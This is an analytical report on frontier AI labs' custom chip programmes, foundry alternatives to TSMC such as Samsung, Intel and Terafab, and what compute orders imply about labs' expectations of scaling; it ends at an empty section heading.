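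Anthropic began to consider designing its own chip in 2026. According to NDTV, it had no chip team in April and might still have decided only to buy chips. On 5 August the company confirmed that it would design a processor together with its future models (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* had already reported early-stage work and talks with a manufacturer.

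By November the team had 15 people. In *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*, Mercer (2026) writes that the team uses Claude for engineering and design, and that Anthropic's engineers think it could make chip design faster than at Nvidia or AMD. They based this on estimates of how those companies work, not on measured times from similar projects, so it is not yet evidence of a shorter schedule. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and The Information's original report, *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*, presents the claim as part of the company's pitch to investors.

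The size of Anthropic's team doesn't show that 15 people are enough when the model does the design work, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) concluded this from that report. A team of 15 can choose an architecture and run simulations, but this one has not had to finish a chip yet, and a design partner may do much of the later work. At $485,000 a year each, the top of the range in a job advert quoted by The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, 15 engineers cost about $7.3 million a year, whereas the cost example earlier in this report assumed 500 engineers.

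SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic wants to build simulated environments in which Claude can learn to test chip designs for mistakes before they go to the foundry, with an emphasis on formal verification. Formal verification uses software to prove mathematically that a circuit behaves as specified for every possible input, whereas an ordinary simulation tries only some of them. Computers can easily check a proof, so the task is well suited to training a model. Verification also takes up a large part of the work on most chips, so doing it much faster would shorten the schedule.

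Reports differ on what the chip is for. SiliconANGLE thought it would probably be an inference chip like Jalapeño, but 24/7 Wall St. says it will both train and run Claude. Anthropic's spending supports the second account. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Research also involves a lot of inference, because labs generate huge amounts of text to train and test their models, so a pure inference chip could be useful for more than a third of the work. But Anthropic would still depend on rented chips for its largest training runs.

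OpenAI reached tape-out 16 months after its first hiring. If Anthropic takes as long from August 2026, it will tape out in December 2027. OpenAI needs about 13 months from tape-out to get its first racks and about two years to get large numbers of chips. On the same schedule, Anthropic would reach those stages at the start and end of 2029. Better AI tools could shorten the design stage, but not the months a wafer spends in the factory. Claude will therefore almost certainly run on other companies' chips until at least 2028.

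### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, the 5 nanometre Maia 100, in 2023. Reuters reported in June 2025 that production of its successor, Maia 200, had slipped by at least six months because of unplanned design changes, a staff shortage and high turnover. Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026.

By Microsoft's figures, Maia 200 does about 10 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, reads 7 terabytes a second from memory and is rated at 750 watts. It is made on the same 3 nanometre generation as Jalapeño and uses slightly more power, but has three quarters of Jalapeño's arithmetic and less than half its bandwidth. Most of the bandwidth gap comes from Maia's older HBM3E memory. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, which had its chip in service almost a year before OpenAI planned to deploy Jalapeño. But text generation depends on memory bandwidth, so a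 chip that launches with older memory has a short useful life.

Holmes and Liu report in *Anthropic Is in Talks to Use Microsoft's AI Chips* that Anthropic has held talks about renting servers with Microsoft's chips. They think winning the lab as a customer would be a coup for Microsoft. Anthropic did a lot to help Amazon's Trainium chips reach high volume and could do the same for Microsoft's Maia. Microsoft can also learn from OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, because its agreement with OpenAI gives it access to the lab's chip designs.

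Meta's difficulty came mainly from the type of work its chips had to do. In 2022 it dropped an inference chip that had done badly in a small trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs, Reuters reported in March 2025. Its next chips, MTIA, were more successful at choosing what to show people on Facebook and Instagram. These recommendation models spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables and do relatively little arithmetic. Meta therefore gave the 2024 version a large amount of cheap memory, the type used in phones, instead of HBM.

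That choice was sensible for recommendations but very bad for language models. The 2024 chip reads about 205 gigabytes a second from its main memory, so it would need a quarter of a second to read the 50-gigabyte model from the first section once, compared with about 3 milliseconds for Jalapeño. To serve large language models, Meta had to design a chip with a different memory system rather than build more MTIAs. Its newer accelerators use N3, but in August Shan and colleagues still grouped Meta's programme with Microsoft's as ones that had not got off the ground.

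Their verdict is probably too broad for Meta, because a chip that handles recommendations for billions of users is useful even if it never runs a chatbot, and it frees Nvidia GPUs for other work. The verdict seems fair for both companies if it is limited to chips for frontier models.

### Why some programmes reached volume

Neither money nor a good design partner explains the difference. Microsoft and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, and Broadcom, which worked on Google's TPUs and on Jalapeño, has also worked with Meta.

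A better explanation is how well each company knew what its chip would have to run. Google designed the first TPU for neural networks that its own products already used. OpenAI could study ChatGPT's traffic and its own plans for future models, and Amazon could ask Anthropic what it needed. Microsoft had to design for language models that mostly came from OpenAI, a separate company with its own plans. Meta knew its workload well, but the workload it most wanted to serve changed after it designed the chip.

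Practice helped Google and Amazon. Shan and colleagues say first-generation chips are generally not competitive, so a company usually has to pay for one or two mediocre chips before it gets a good one. Google could use its early TPUs for internal work where they didn't need to beat the best GPU at everything. A programme whose first chip has to beat Nvidia's is more likely to be cancelled, as Meta's was in 2022.

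OpenAI seems to be an exception, though its team were not really beginners. Richard Ho had worked on Google's TPUs before he joined the company, and he brought some of Google's practice with him. The team also reduced the risk of building the wrong chip by choosing the newest memory available, keeping the design general enough for other labs' models, and using one type of chip for all stages of inference. A general chip is more likely to remain useful if models change before late 2027.

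Newcomers may be able to catch up by using AI to write the software for their chips. Google's engineers spent years making TPUs easy to program, and Nvidia's software has kept many customers from leaving. OpenAI started from nothing and had three unfamiliar models running fast within two months, largely because Codex could write the low-level code. Microsoft and Meta began their programmes before AI models could do this well, but both can now use similar tools. If those tools are the reason for OpenAI's speed, the two companies' next chips should take less time to become useful.

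Five programmes are too few to separate these causes, and one of the apparent successes has yet to reach volume. Jalapeño will have passed the stage at which Meta's first inference chip failed only if its small deployment this winter goes well. Anthropic shares some of OpenAI's advantages, including detailed knowledge of its own models and strong AI tools. Its engineers have also used TPUs and Trainium heavily enough to know where both waste time, but the company has not yet shown that it can finish a chip.

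## Can a lab avoid TSMC by using Samsung, Intel or a factory of its own?

A lab can move some of its chips away from TSMC, but through 2028 this would add only a few gigawatts a year to the industry's supply. Samsung is the most realistic alternative for making accelerator dies, especially for a lab that has no existing design to move. Intel may be more useful for packaging. Terafab, the factory that Elon Musk's companies are building in Texas, will probably make few or no accelerators before 2029, and TSMC might end up running it.

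The shortage of capacity at TSMC gives customers a good reason to look elsewhere. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reported in February that customers had booked all of TSMC's 3 nanometre capacity through 2026 and 2027, and that some large customers were considering Samsung and Intel.

### What changes when a design moves

A lab that switches foundries can keep its chip's architecture and most of the code that describes the circuits, but not the layout. A design partner builds the layout from standard cells, which are small ready-made logic circuits that the foundry has drawn for one process. Another foundry's cells have different shapes, speeds and spacing rules, so the partner has to place and connect billions of transistors again and recheck that every signal arrives on time.

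Licensed blocks can be harder to move to another process. The circuits that drive the HBM and the network links are partly analogue, so they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. Suppliers design and test these blocks for one process at a time, usually starting with the processes that have the most customers. A lab that moves to a less popular process may therefore have to wait for its memory interface, and it also needs new masks and test wafers.

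If the new process packs transistors less densely, a die that already fills the reticle no longer fits. The lab then has to remove some cores or split the chip in two.

Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 phone processor in 2015. The two versions did the same job, but Samsung's measured 96 square millimetres and TSMC's about 104. Tesla is also using both companies for AI5, its newest chip for cars and robots. Musk said in November 2025 that the two versions would differ slightly, because the companies turn a design into a physical chip differently, but that Tesla's software should run identically on both.

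No lab has published what such a move costs. If it costs half of the $500 million used earlier for a complete design, it adds about $3,100 per chip over 80,000 chips, or about $310 over the 800,000 chips in a gigawatt. A second foundry therefore makes much more sense for a lab that buys a gigawatt of chips. A lab designing its first chip can avoid this cost by choosing Samsung or Intel from the start.

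### When a cheaper wafer costs more

Suppose a rival foundry charges 20% less per wafer than TSMC, but its wafers have more defects. The table uses the reticle-sized die from the fabrication section, which still works with up to two defects in its cores.

| | TSMC | Rival with some more defects | Rival with many more defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Price per wafer | $25,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
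| Usable dies per wafer | 49 | 36 | 24 |
| Cost per usable die | $510 | $560 | $830 |

The rival is cheaper only if its discount is larger than its yield disadvantage. With wafer price $p$ and yield $Y$, the two foundries cost the same when

$$\frac{p_{\text{rival}}}{p_{\text{TSMC}}} = \frac{Y_{\text{rival}}}{Y_{\text{TSMC}}}$$

At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the rival would have to charge about $12,200 per wafer, less than half of TSMC's price. Defects matter much less for a phone processor of one square centimetre. At this rival 74% of the chips would work, compared with 90% at TSMC, so with the 20% discount each working chip would still cost about 2% less than TSMC's.

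Even so, the extra $320 per die is less than 3% of the cost of a $12,000 accelerator. A slower process would cost the lab more. In the earlier break-even example, a custom chip with 80% of a merchant chip's performance saved $12,000. If a weaker process lowered performance to 72%, the saving would fall by $2,400 per chip, to $9,600.

Differences this large do occur. Qualcomm moved a phone processor from Samsung's 4 nanometre process to TSMC's in 2022, about half a year after launching it, and claimed roughly 30% better power efficiency. Qualcomm also made other adjustments, so the change of foundry may not account for the whole gain.

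Low yield also uses up capacity, since the worse rival in the table needs twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. That matters little if its production lines would otherwise stand idle. A lab that can't get more wafers from TSMC gains from every working die it can buy elsewhere.

### Samsung

Samsung is the only company that makes leading-edge logic, HBM and advanced packages, so it could in principle supply nearly a whole accelerator. It introduced nanosheet transistors in 2022, at 3 nanometres, three years before TSMC did. But its early start won it few customers, and it has only about 6% of the foundry market.

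Yield is the main doubt. Samsung doesn't publish its yields, but Korean press reports from around the end of 2025 put the yield of its first 2 nanometre phone processor at roughly 50 to 60%. If a die of one square centimetre yields 55%, the process has about 0.6 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, the accelerator die in the table would yield 8%, or about five dies per wafer. Splitting it into two halves that each tolerate one defective core would give about 15 complete chips per wafer. Samsung has had most of a year to improve since those reports, so any maker of large accelerators should ask for newer figures.

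Tesla is the most important test of Samsung as an alternative to TSMC. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract, running through 2033, for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Taylor, Texas. By August 2026 the Taylor factory was already making some of Tesla's AI5 chips, with TSMC making the rest. The AI6 contract averages about $2 billion a year, enough for around 100,000 wafers at $20,000 each. This is a serious commitment, but TSMC shipped about 12 times as many 3 nanometre wafers in 2025.

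OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it is working with Samsung on next-generation chips, but it didn't specify whether Samsung would supply memory, manufacture logic or help with the design, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*. Memory is the safest guess, since Samsung reportedly already supplies the HBM4 for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. The work could also involve the logic die that sits beneath each HBM4 stack and controls it, which Samsung makes on its 4 nanometre process. A customer could ask for a special version of this die without moving its accelerator away from TSMC.

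OpenAI has a reason to want a second foundry. Ehsan reports that Broadcom expects to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027 and sees a path to more than five in 2028. At 29,500 wafers per gigawatt, five gigawatts would need about 148,000 N3 wafers. Broadcom is developing OpenAI's third-generation chip, so Samsung hasn't replaced Broadcom as design partner. But Broadcom could send a finished design to either TSMC or Samsung.

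Anthropic is a stronger candidate for Samsung's logic lines. Martindale described Samsung as the reported manufacturing partner for Anthropic's planned chip, and Anthropic has no earlier design of its own to move to Samsung. But if its programme followed OpenAI's schedule, Anthropic would get large numbers of chips only at the end of 2029, so an agreement with Samsung wouldn't relieve its shortage by 2028.

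### Intel

Intel's newest process in volume production is 18A, a 2 nanometre-class process. It uses nanosheet transistors and delivers power through wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more space on the front for signals. Back-side power also makes it harder to move a chip from TSMC's N3 to 18A, because the chip's layout was designed with power and signal wires sharing the front, and the extra layers change how heat escapes.

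In October 2025, Intel's finance chief said that 18A yields were good enough to supply products but too low for normal profits, and that he expected them to reach an acceptable industry level by 2027. Intel was selling its own laptop processors, whose dies are much smaller than an accelerator's, so an outside customer with a reticle-sized die would be taking a bigger risk.

Few outside customers had adopted Intel's 18A process by then. Microsoft and Amazon both announced plans to use it in 2024, but Intel's foundry business earned only $307 million from external customers in its most recent full year (The Next Web, 2026), about as much as TSMC takes in every 15 hours at its third-quarter rate.

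Intel hopes to sell its next process, 14A, widely. In July 2025 the company warned that it might stop developing 14A if it couldn't find a major customer, which is a good reason for a lab to hesitate. Terafab's interest makes Intel less likely to abandon the process. Musk said in April 2026 that Terafab planned to use 14A and that the process would probably be fairly mature by the time the factory grew.

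The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The stake makes Intel less likely to abandon manufacturing, and some customers may order from Intel to please Washington. But it doesn't improve Intel's yields. Nvidia invested $5 billion soon afterwards without committing to have Intel make its GPUs.

Intel's packaging is easier to adopt because a lab can still have its logic dies made at TSMC. In TSMC's CoWoS packaging, a silicon interposer lies under all the dies. Intel's alternative, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), places small silicon bridges only where two dies connect. If a package needs 12 bridges of 50 square millimetres, they use 600 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 4,300 for an interposer five times the reticle limit. The saving grows as packages get larger.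 EMIB still requires a new package design, and large packages can bend as they heat up, which may break connections.

EMIB would have been very useful in early 2025, when CoWoS capacity limited accelerator output. It helps less when N3 wafers are the scarcest input, since extra packaging lines can't produce chips without dies. It could become valuable again if TSMC's new N3 factories open faster than its packaging lines.

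### Terafab

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Intel joined in April. The project aims to produce a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing capacity a year, about 50 times what Musk said the whole industry produces. He told TSMC's chief executive that Terafab wouldn't exist if TSMC could meet his companies' demand, according to Mujtaba's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist if the Foundry*. He also said that Tesla and SpaceX would remain major TSMC customers.

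The factory will make inference chips for Tesla's robots and driverless cars, and high-power chips for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* describes it as exclusively for Musk's companies. It would help other labs only if it led Tesla and SpaceX to order less from TSMC and Samsung.

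The site will combine circuit design, mask making, logic, memory and packaging, which normally happen in different places. SpaceX hopes this will let engineers test and correct designs faster. But shipping between factories takes days, while a wafer spends months inside them, so using a single site may save little time except on experiments. Tesla is building a separate research factory in Austin for experiments. Musk said it would cost roughly $3 billion and produce perhaps a few thousand wafers a month.

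#### Cost and commitments

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| First phase | $16.8 billion |
| Up to four phases | $55 billion to $119 billion |
| Spending that the county tax agreement requires by the end of 2030 | $5 billion |
| State grant | $30 million |

Manufacturing Dive gives the range for all four phases, and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) reports the grant. TSMC has pledged $265 billion for a site in Arizona with at least ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, which is at most about $26 billion per factory. Terafab's first phase therefore costs less than one typical TSMC factory there, although it is also supposed to include memory and packaging.

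The partners have promised much less in contracts than in public. In May, before its stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed that it had agreed only a general framework with Tesla and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project (Electrek, 2026). SpaceX also expected to keep buying "a significant portion of our compute hardware from third-party suppliers", according to Tom's Hardware. Companies list risks cautiously in such filings, but SpaceX would have had reason to disclose a binding agreement too. The August announcement settled the site and the first budget, but it doesn't show that Intel has signed a final contract.

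#### The timetable

Builders had poured concrete foundations at the main Terafab site by late September, according to Jin (2026), *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. On 20 October, Musk said Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him as putting "big error bars" on that date because "we don't know if we will actually achieve this or not".

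The target leaves about two years from the first foundations to volume production. TSMC took about four and a half years from announcing its first Arizona factory, in May 2020, to producing chips there in volume. Its second will have taken almost five years if production starts in the third quarter of 2027 as planned. TSMC had already run both factories' manufacturing processes in Taiwan and could send experienced engineers. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nanometre chips with technology from IBM, plans to start volume production in 2027, about five years after its founding.

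Terafab may build faster than TSMC did in Arizona, where disputes over labour and unfamiliar rules caused delays. But it would need to install and tune hundreds of machines with a new workforce, using an Intel process that isn't in volume production yet. A Texas tax agreement lists construction as running from December 2026 to the end of December 2028, so Musk's target of volume production in the third quarter of 2028 falls before construction is due to finish. Even if Terafab met that target, most wafers started that autumn would become finished chips in 2029.

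#### Machines and memory

Terafab has to buy EUV machines from ASML like everyone else, and Zuhair names ASML's production rate as one of the project's limits. At the lithography section's figure of 2.4 to 3.4 machines per gigawatt, making a terawatt of chips a year would take 2,400 to 3,400 machines, or 22 to 31 years of ASML's planned 2028 output. At the fastest machine speed considered in that section, it would still take ten years of that output.

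Terafab has informally told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, with about 700,000 for memory and the rest for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. If each gigawatt needs 29,500 logic wafers and 169,000 memory wafers, that would be enough logic for about 120 gigawatts a year and enough memory for about 50. A terawatt a year would take about eight times as much logic and twenty times as much memory. Chips for cars and robots need less memory, and chips that run hotter need fewer wafers per gigawatt, but neither is likely to close the gap.

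Terafab's planned memory output would rival Samsung's estimated capacity for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. Intel can contribute little to memory production, since it stopped making DRAM in the 1980s. Terafab would need another partner or years to develop the technology itself.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Terafab's buyers have visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. This suggests that the project is serious, but the toolmakers may have to delay other customers' machines to deliver that quickly.

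#### TSMC's condition

On TSMC's October earnings call, C. C. Wei confirmed that the company was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He left ownership open but insisted that TSMC would have to run the factory, according to the transcript in 张's report. TSMC had also sent a team to assess Texas as a location for its own expansion. Duprey (2026) also treats control of the factory as TSMC's one firm condition in *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*.

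*Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relays a DigiTimes report that Musk had softened his position and that TSMC could build and operate the Terafab. TSMC has a similar arrangement in Dresden, where it will run a factory it is still building. It owns 70% of that project, and three customers own 10% each.

Such a deal would make Terafab much more likely to produce good chips on time. But Musk's companies would still depend on TSMC's engineers and processes, which would defeat part of the purpose of owning a factory. Intel would probably lose its largest prospective customer for 14A. The choice between Intel and TSMC also affects which machines Terafab orders, since Intel has developed 14A to use High-NA lithography and TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA in production until 2030.

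### Paying for a supplier's factory

A lab can also pay its existing suppliers to expand. A customer that pays for a production line or promises to buy its output takes on much of the supplier's risk that the factory will stand empty.

Electronics companies have funded their suppliers before. In 2005, Apple paid five memory makers $1.25 billion in advance to secure flash memory. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid about €1.4 billion towards ASML's research and bought €3.9 billion of its shares, mainly to speed up the development of EUV. The money helped to create the technology but didn't increase supply quickly, because chipmakers only began using EUV in volume about seven years later.

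Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that customers were offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and their EUV machines. It didn't name the customers or report that SK Hynix had accepted. SK Hynix has some reason to refuse, because it can already sell everything it makes, and a customer that pays for a line will want guaranteed supply and probably a lower price.

A large lab could afford the EUV machines. In the lithography section's example, making the memory for one gigawatt a year requires about 1.4 of them. Patel's figures imply a price of about $340 million per machine, so these would cost roughly $490 million, or 1% of the $50 billion needed to build a gigawatt of AI computing. The clean room and other equipment cost more, but a large lab could still pay a substantial part of the total.

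Money does less to shorten the wait for machines. If SK Hynix buys an EUV machine that ASML would otherwise have sold to Micron, SK Hynix's customer gets more HBM, but the industry's total output doesn't increase. That total grows only if the customer commits early enough for ASML and its suppliers to expand. A payment promised in 2026 could plausibly fund memory production in 2028 if SK Hynix already had a suitable building or could finish one quickly.

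### How much could arrive by 2028

No company publishes its planned accelerator output for 2028, so the volumes below are assumptions. For Samsung and Intel, the table uses an assumed defect density of 0.3 per square centimetre. This halves the number of working dies per wafer, so a gigawatt needs twice as many wafers, or 59,000.

| Route | Assumption for 2028 | AI capacity in the year |
|---|---|---|
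| Samsung's foundry | 20,000 wafers a month for accelerators | about 4 GW |
| Intel's foundry | 10,000 wafers a month for accelerators | about 2 GW |
| Intel's packaging | N3 wafers are still the tightest limit | almost none |
| Terafab | production starts on time | almost none before 2029 |
| Customer-financed HBM | 50,000 extra memory wafers a month | memory for about 3.5 GW |

The memory row can't be added to the others, because accelerators need both memory and logic. Samsung and Intel together would add about 6 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the 65 to 80 given in the lithography section as a plausible ceiling for 2028. They wouldn't raise that ceiling by much, because their new machines would come from the same ASML output. The real gain would come from machines they already own but don't fully use.

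Samsung's figure is the most uncertain. At the 0.6 defects per square centimetre implied by the old yield reports, its wafers would supply less than one gigawatt of large single-die accelerators. At the TSMC defect rate used in the example, they would supply about eight gigawatts. Even four gigawatts would be most of what Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy that year, so a second foundry could matter a great deal to one lab even if it hardly changed the industry's total.

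## What does a chip programme reveal about a lab's expectations?

A lab that orders chips must expect to need them, because they take one to three years to arrive and it may have to pay for them even if it no longer wants them. Commentators often infer that the lab expects scaling to continue, so that more computing power will keep making its AI better. But it may need the chips for other reasons, such as a growing number of customers for the models it already has. An order is evidence that a lab expects scaling to continue only if a lab that expected a plateau would have been less likely to place it.

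A chip team or a first design is weak evidence that a lab expects rapid growth. Firm orders for several gigawatts of chips are fairly strong evidence, though they don't show whether the lab expects the growth to come from larger training runs.

### How far an order should shift the odds

Let $S$ stand for "the lab expects scaling to continue", $F$ for "the lab expects a plateau" and $A$ for the action an observer sees. Bayes' rule gives

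$$\frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(F \mid A)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid F)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the action is if the lab expects scaling to continue.

Suppose an observer starts at even odds. If 90% of labs that expect scaling would hire a chip team, and 60% of labs that expect a plateau would too, the ratio is 1.5 and seeing a lab hire one raises the probability of $S$ from 50% to 60%. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would place a non-cancellable order for gigawatts of chips, the ratio is 4 and seeing such an order raises the probability from 50% to 80%. These percentages are illustrative, since there are far too few labs to measure them.

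Once a lab's order for gigawatts of its own chip is public, knowing that it hired a chip team adds almost nothing, because a lab that places such an order has nearly always hired a team first. Multiplying the two ratios would therefore count much of the same evidence twice, and the resulting 86% chance that a lab with both expects scaling would be too high. The result also depends on the starting odds. The heads of the leading labs say they expect rapid progress, and an observer who already gives an 80% chance that they do would move only to 86% on the hiring alone, or to 94% on the order alone.

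### Why size matters more than existence

A custom chip can pay for itself after about 42,000 units, which together draw roughly 52 megawatts. According to 22V Research (2026), Anthropic had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the start of 2026, nearly 40 times as much. A lab of that size would have enough work for its own chip even if it stopped growing.

A plateau might even make a custom chip more attractive. If models stopped changing, a lab could fit a chip closely to one design and use it for years. Rapid progress makes specialised chips obsolete, as Meta found when its priorities shifted to language models. The likelihood ratio for the mere existence of a programme could therefore be close to 1.

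The size of the orders is more informative. 22V Research added up Anthropic's agreements and concluded that the company's computing capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts to over 30 by the end of the decade, though 22V warned that the timing was imprecise. That is growth by a factor of 15 in four or five years, or 1.7 to 2.0 times a year. The power that AI uses has recently grown by about 1.94 times a year, so Anthropic has arranged to roughly keep up with the trend.

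Anthropic's share prospectus makes it possible to check how much growth these plans require. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the totals from the 10 November version:

| Period | Purchase and lease obligations |
|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| From then to the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |
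| Total | $900.9 billion |

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. The first year's obligations slightly exceed that yearly rate, and later obligations average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. To keep that ratio while spending $117 billion a year on computing, it would need annual revenue of about $240 billion, or 3.6 times the third-quarter rate. That increase is modest by recent standards, because third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier.

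A lab that expected its models to stop improving could still place these orders if it thought businesses would take years to adopt them. That would be a riskier bet, since competitors would catch up and prices would fall. Anthropic lists lower token prices as a risk. Orders of this size seem about four times as likely from a lab that expects its models to keep improving as from one that expects them to stop.

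Orders can also understate what a lab expects. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company planned its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, EconoTimes reports. A company that plans this way expects to grow faster than its orders suggest. But Anthropic signed most of its current agreements in 2026, after demand had exceeded its capacity, and may have become less cautious.

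### Other reasons to design or order chips

A custom chip lets a lab avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, which is a good reason to want one whatever the lab thinks about scaling. That explains why a lab chooses custom chips over Nvidia's, but not why it would order several gigawatts of either.

A chip team can also help a lab negotiate with Nvidia. A team of 15 costs about $7 million a year, and if it got Nvidia to take 1% off a $5 billion order, the lab would save $50 million. Hiring the team could pay off even if the lab never meant to finish a chip. Anthropic can already threaten to use TPUs or Trainium instead of GPUs, so its own chip may give it more leverage over Google, Amazon and Broadcom than over Nvidia. Bargaining can't explain firm orders, though, because the lab owes the money however the negotiations turn out.

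Scarcity is a better explanation for long contracts. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. Largely because of these purchases and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic didn't publish the premium, but if it was 50%, long contracts for the same capacity would have saved about $1.7 billion, three times the loss. With short-term prices that high, even a lab that expected only steady demand would want multi-year contracts, but it would have little reason to sign for several times its current needs.

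Demand for existing models is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When Anthropic (2026) announced its April agreement with Google and Broadcom, it gave both customer demand and frontier development as reasons. Its yearly revenue rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. But those sales grew while Claude was improving quickly, so a lab that forecasts much higher sales probably expects better models too.

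Labs also want to impress investors. Anthropic told them in a draft prospectus that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report. Both that claim and announcements about chip design help a company sell shares to pay for computing.

Binding contracts are a much less reliable way to impress investors. An S-1 is the form a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic owes much of the money for compute whatever happens, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have avoided that mismatch.

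### Training and inference

Even strong evidence that a lab expects scaling to continue may not show which kind of scaling it expects. OpenAI's Jalapeño is an inference chip, so an order for it is equally consistent with a lab expecting larger training runs to produce better models and with a lab expecting models to improve only by working longer on each problem.

Suppose an observer considers three possibilities equally likely: the lab expects training scaling to continue, it expects only inference scaling, or it expects neither and is just planning for more customers. A lab with either of the first two expectations has a 40% chance of ordering gigawatts of inference chips, and a lab with the third has a 10% chance. If the lab places such an order, the probabilities become 44%, 44% and 11%. The observer is now much more confident that the lab expects some form of scaling, but has learned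 nothing about which form.

TPUs and Trainium chips can do both jobs, so orders for them don't settle the matter either. How a lab uses the chips it already has is better evidence. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, out of the $8.9 billion computing bill that Downing described. Most of the rest went to research and development.

A lab that thought larger training runs were no longer worthwhile would presumably cut research computing first, since customers pay for the rest. If research stayed above two thirds of Anthropic's computing as the total grew tenfold, that would be much better evidence than the growth alone that Anthropic still thought larger runs were worthwhile. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because research also involves a great deal of inference.

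Anthropic has also stated an expectation directly, warning in its 2 November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo. Companies tend to include every risk they can think of in a prospectus, but they can also face lawsuits for misleading investors, so the warning is more informative than a remark at a conference. It is also more specific than a chip order.

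### Which steps cost the most to reverse

An action is better evidence of a belief if it would be expensive for a lab that didn't hold that belief. The table ranks the main steps by that standard. The costs come from earlier examples in this report, and the likelihood ratios are illustrative.

| Step | Rough cost | Loss if the lab backs out | Likelihood ratio | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
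| Announcing a chip | almost nothing | some credibility | 1.1 | 52% |
| Hiring a team of 15 | $7 million a year | some months of pay | 1.5 | 60% |
| Tape-out | $500 million | nearly all of it | 2 | 67% |
| Prepaying for a gigawatt's wafers and memory | $2.7 billion | whatever it can't resell | 4 | 80% |
| Financing a factory | up to $26 billion | depends on who else wants the output | 5 | 83% |

The prepayment figure assumes 19,600 accelerator wafers at $25,000 each, which comes to $490 million. It also assumes that memory costs 4.5 times as much as logic, as it did in 2025.

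Tape-out is expensive, but it ranks low as evidence of a large lab's expectations because the lab can easily afford it. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or about $500 million every eight days. The same tape-out would be much stronger evidence from a small company, which would be betting its survival on the chip.

How much a lab would lose by backing out of a chip order depends on whether somebody else would take it over. In late 2026 other customers would take a lab's unused wafer capacity, so a lab could probably leave a wafer contract cheaply. Finished custom chips are harder to pass on, because few outsiders have software for them. An order for them is therefore a stronger commitment than an equally large order for Nvidia's GPUs, which a lab could rent out. But if AI progress stalled everywhere, most buyers would cut their orders at once, and even GPUs would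 lose much of their value.

A chip factory runs for decades, so anyone who finances one must expect demand to last well beyond the next generation of models. But the factory can supply other companies, so financing it is more a bet on the industry than on one lab's plans. No frontier lab is known to have paid for a supplier's factory. The closest case is Terafab, whose partners have made few binding commitments so far.

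### What is binding in the gigawatt agreements

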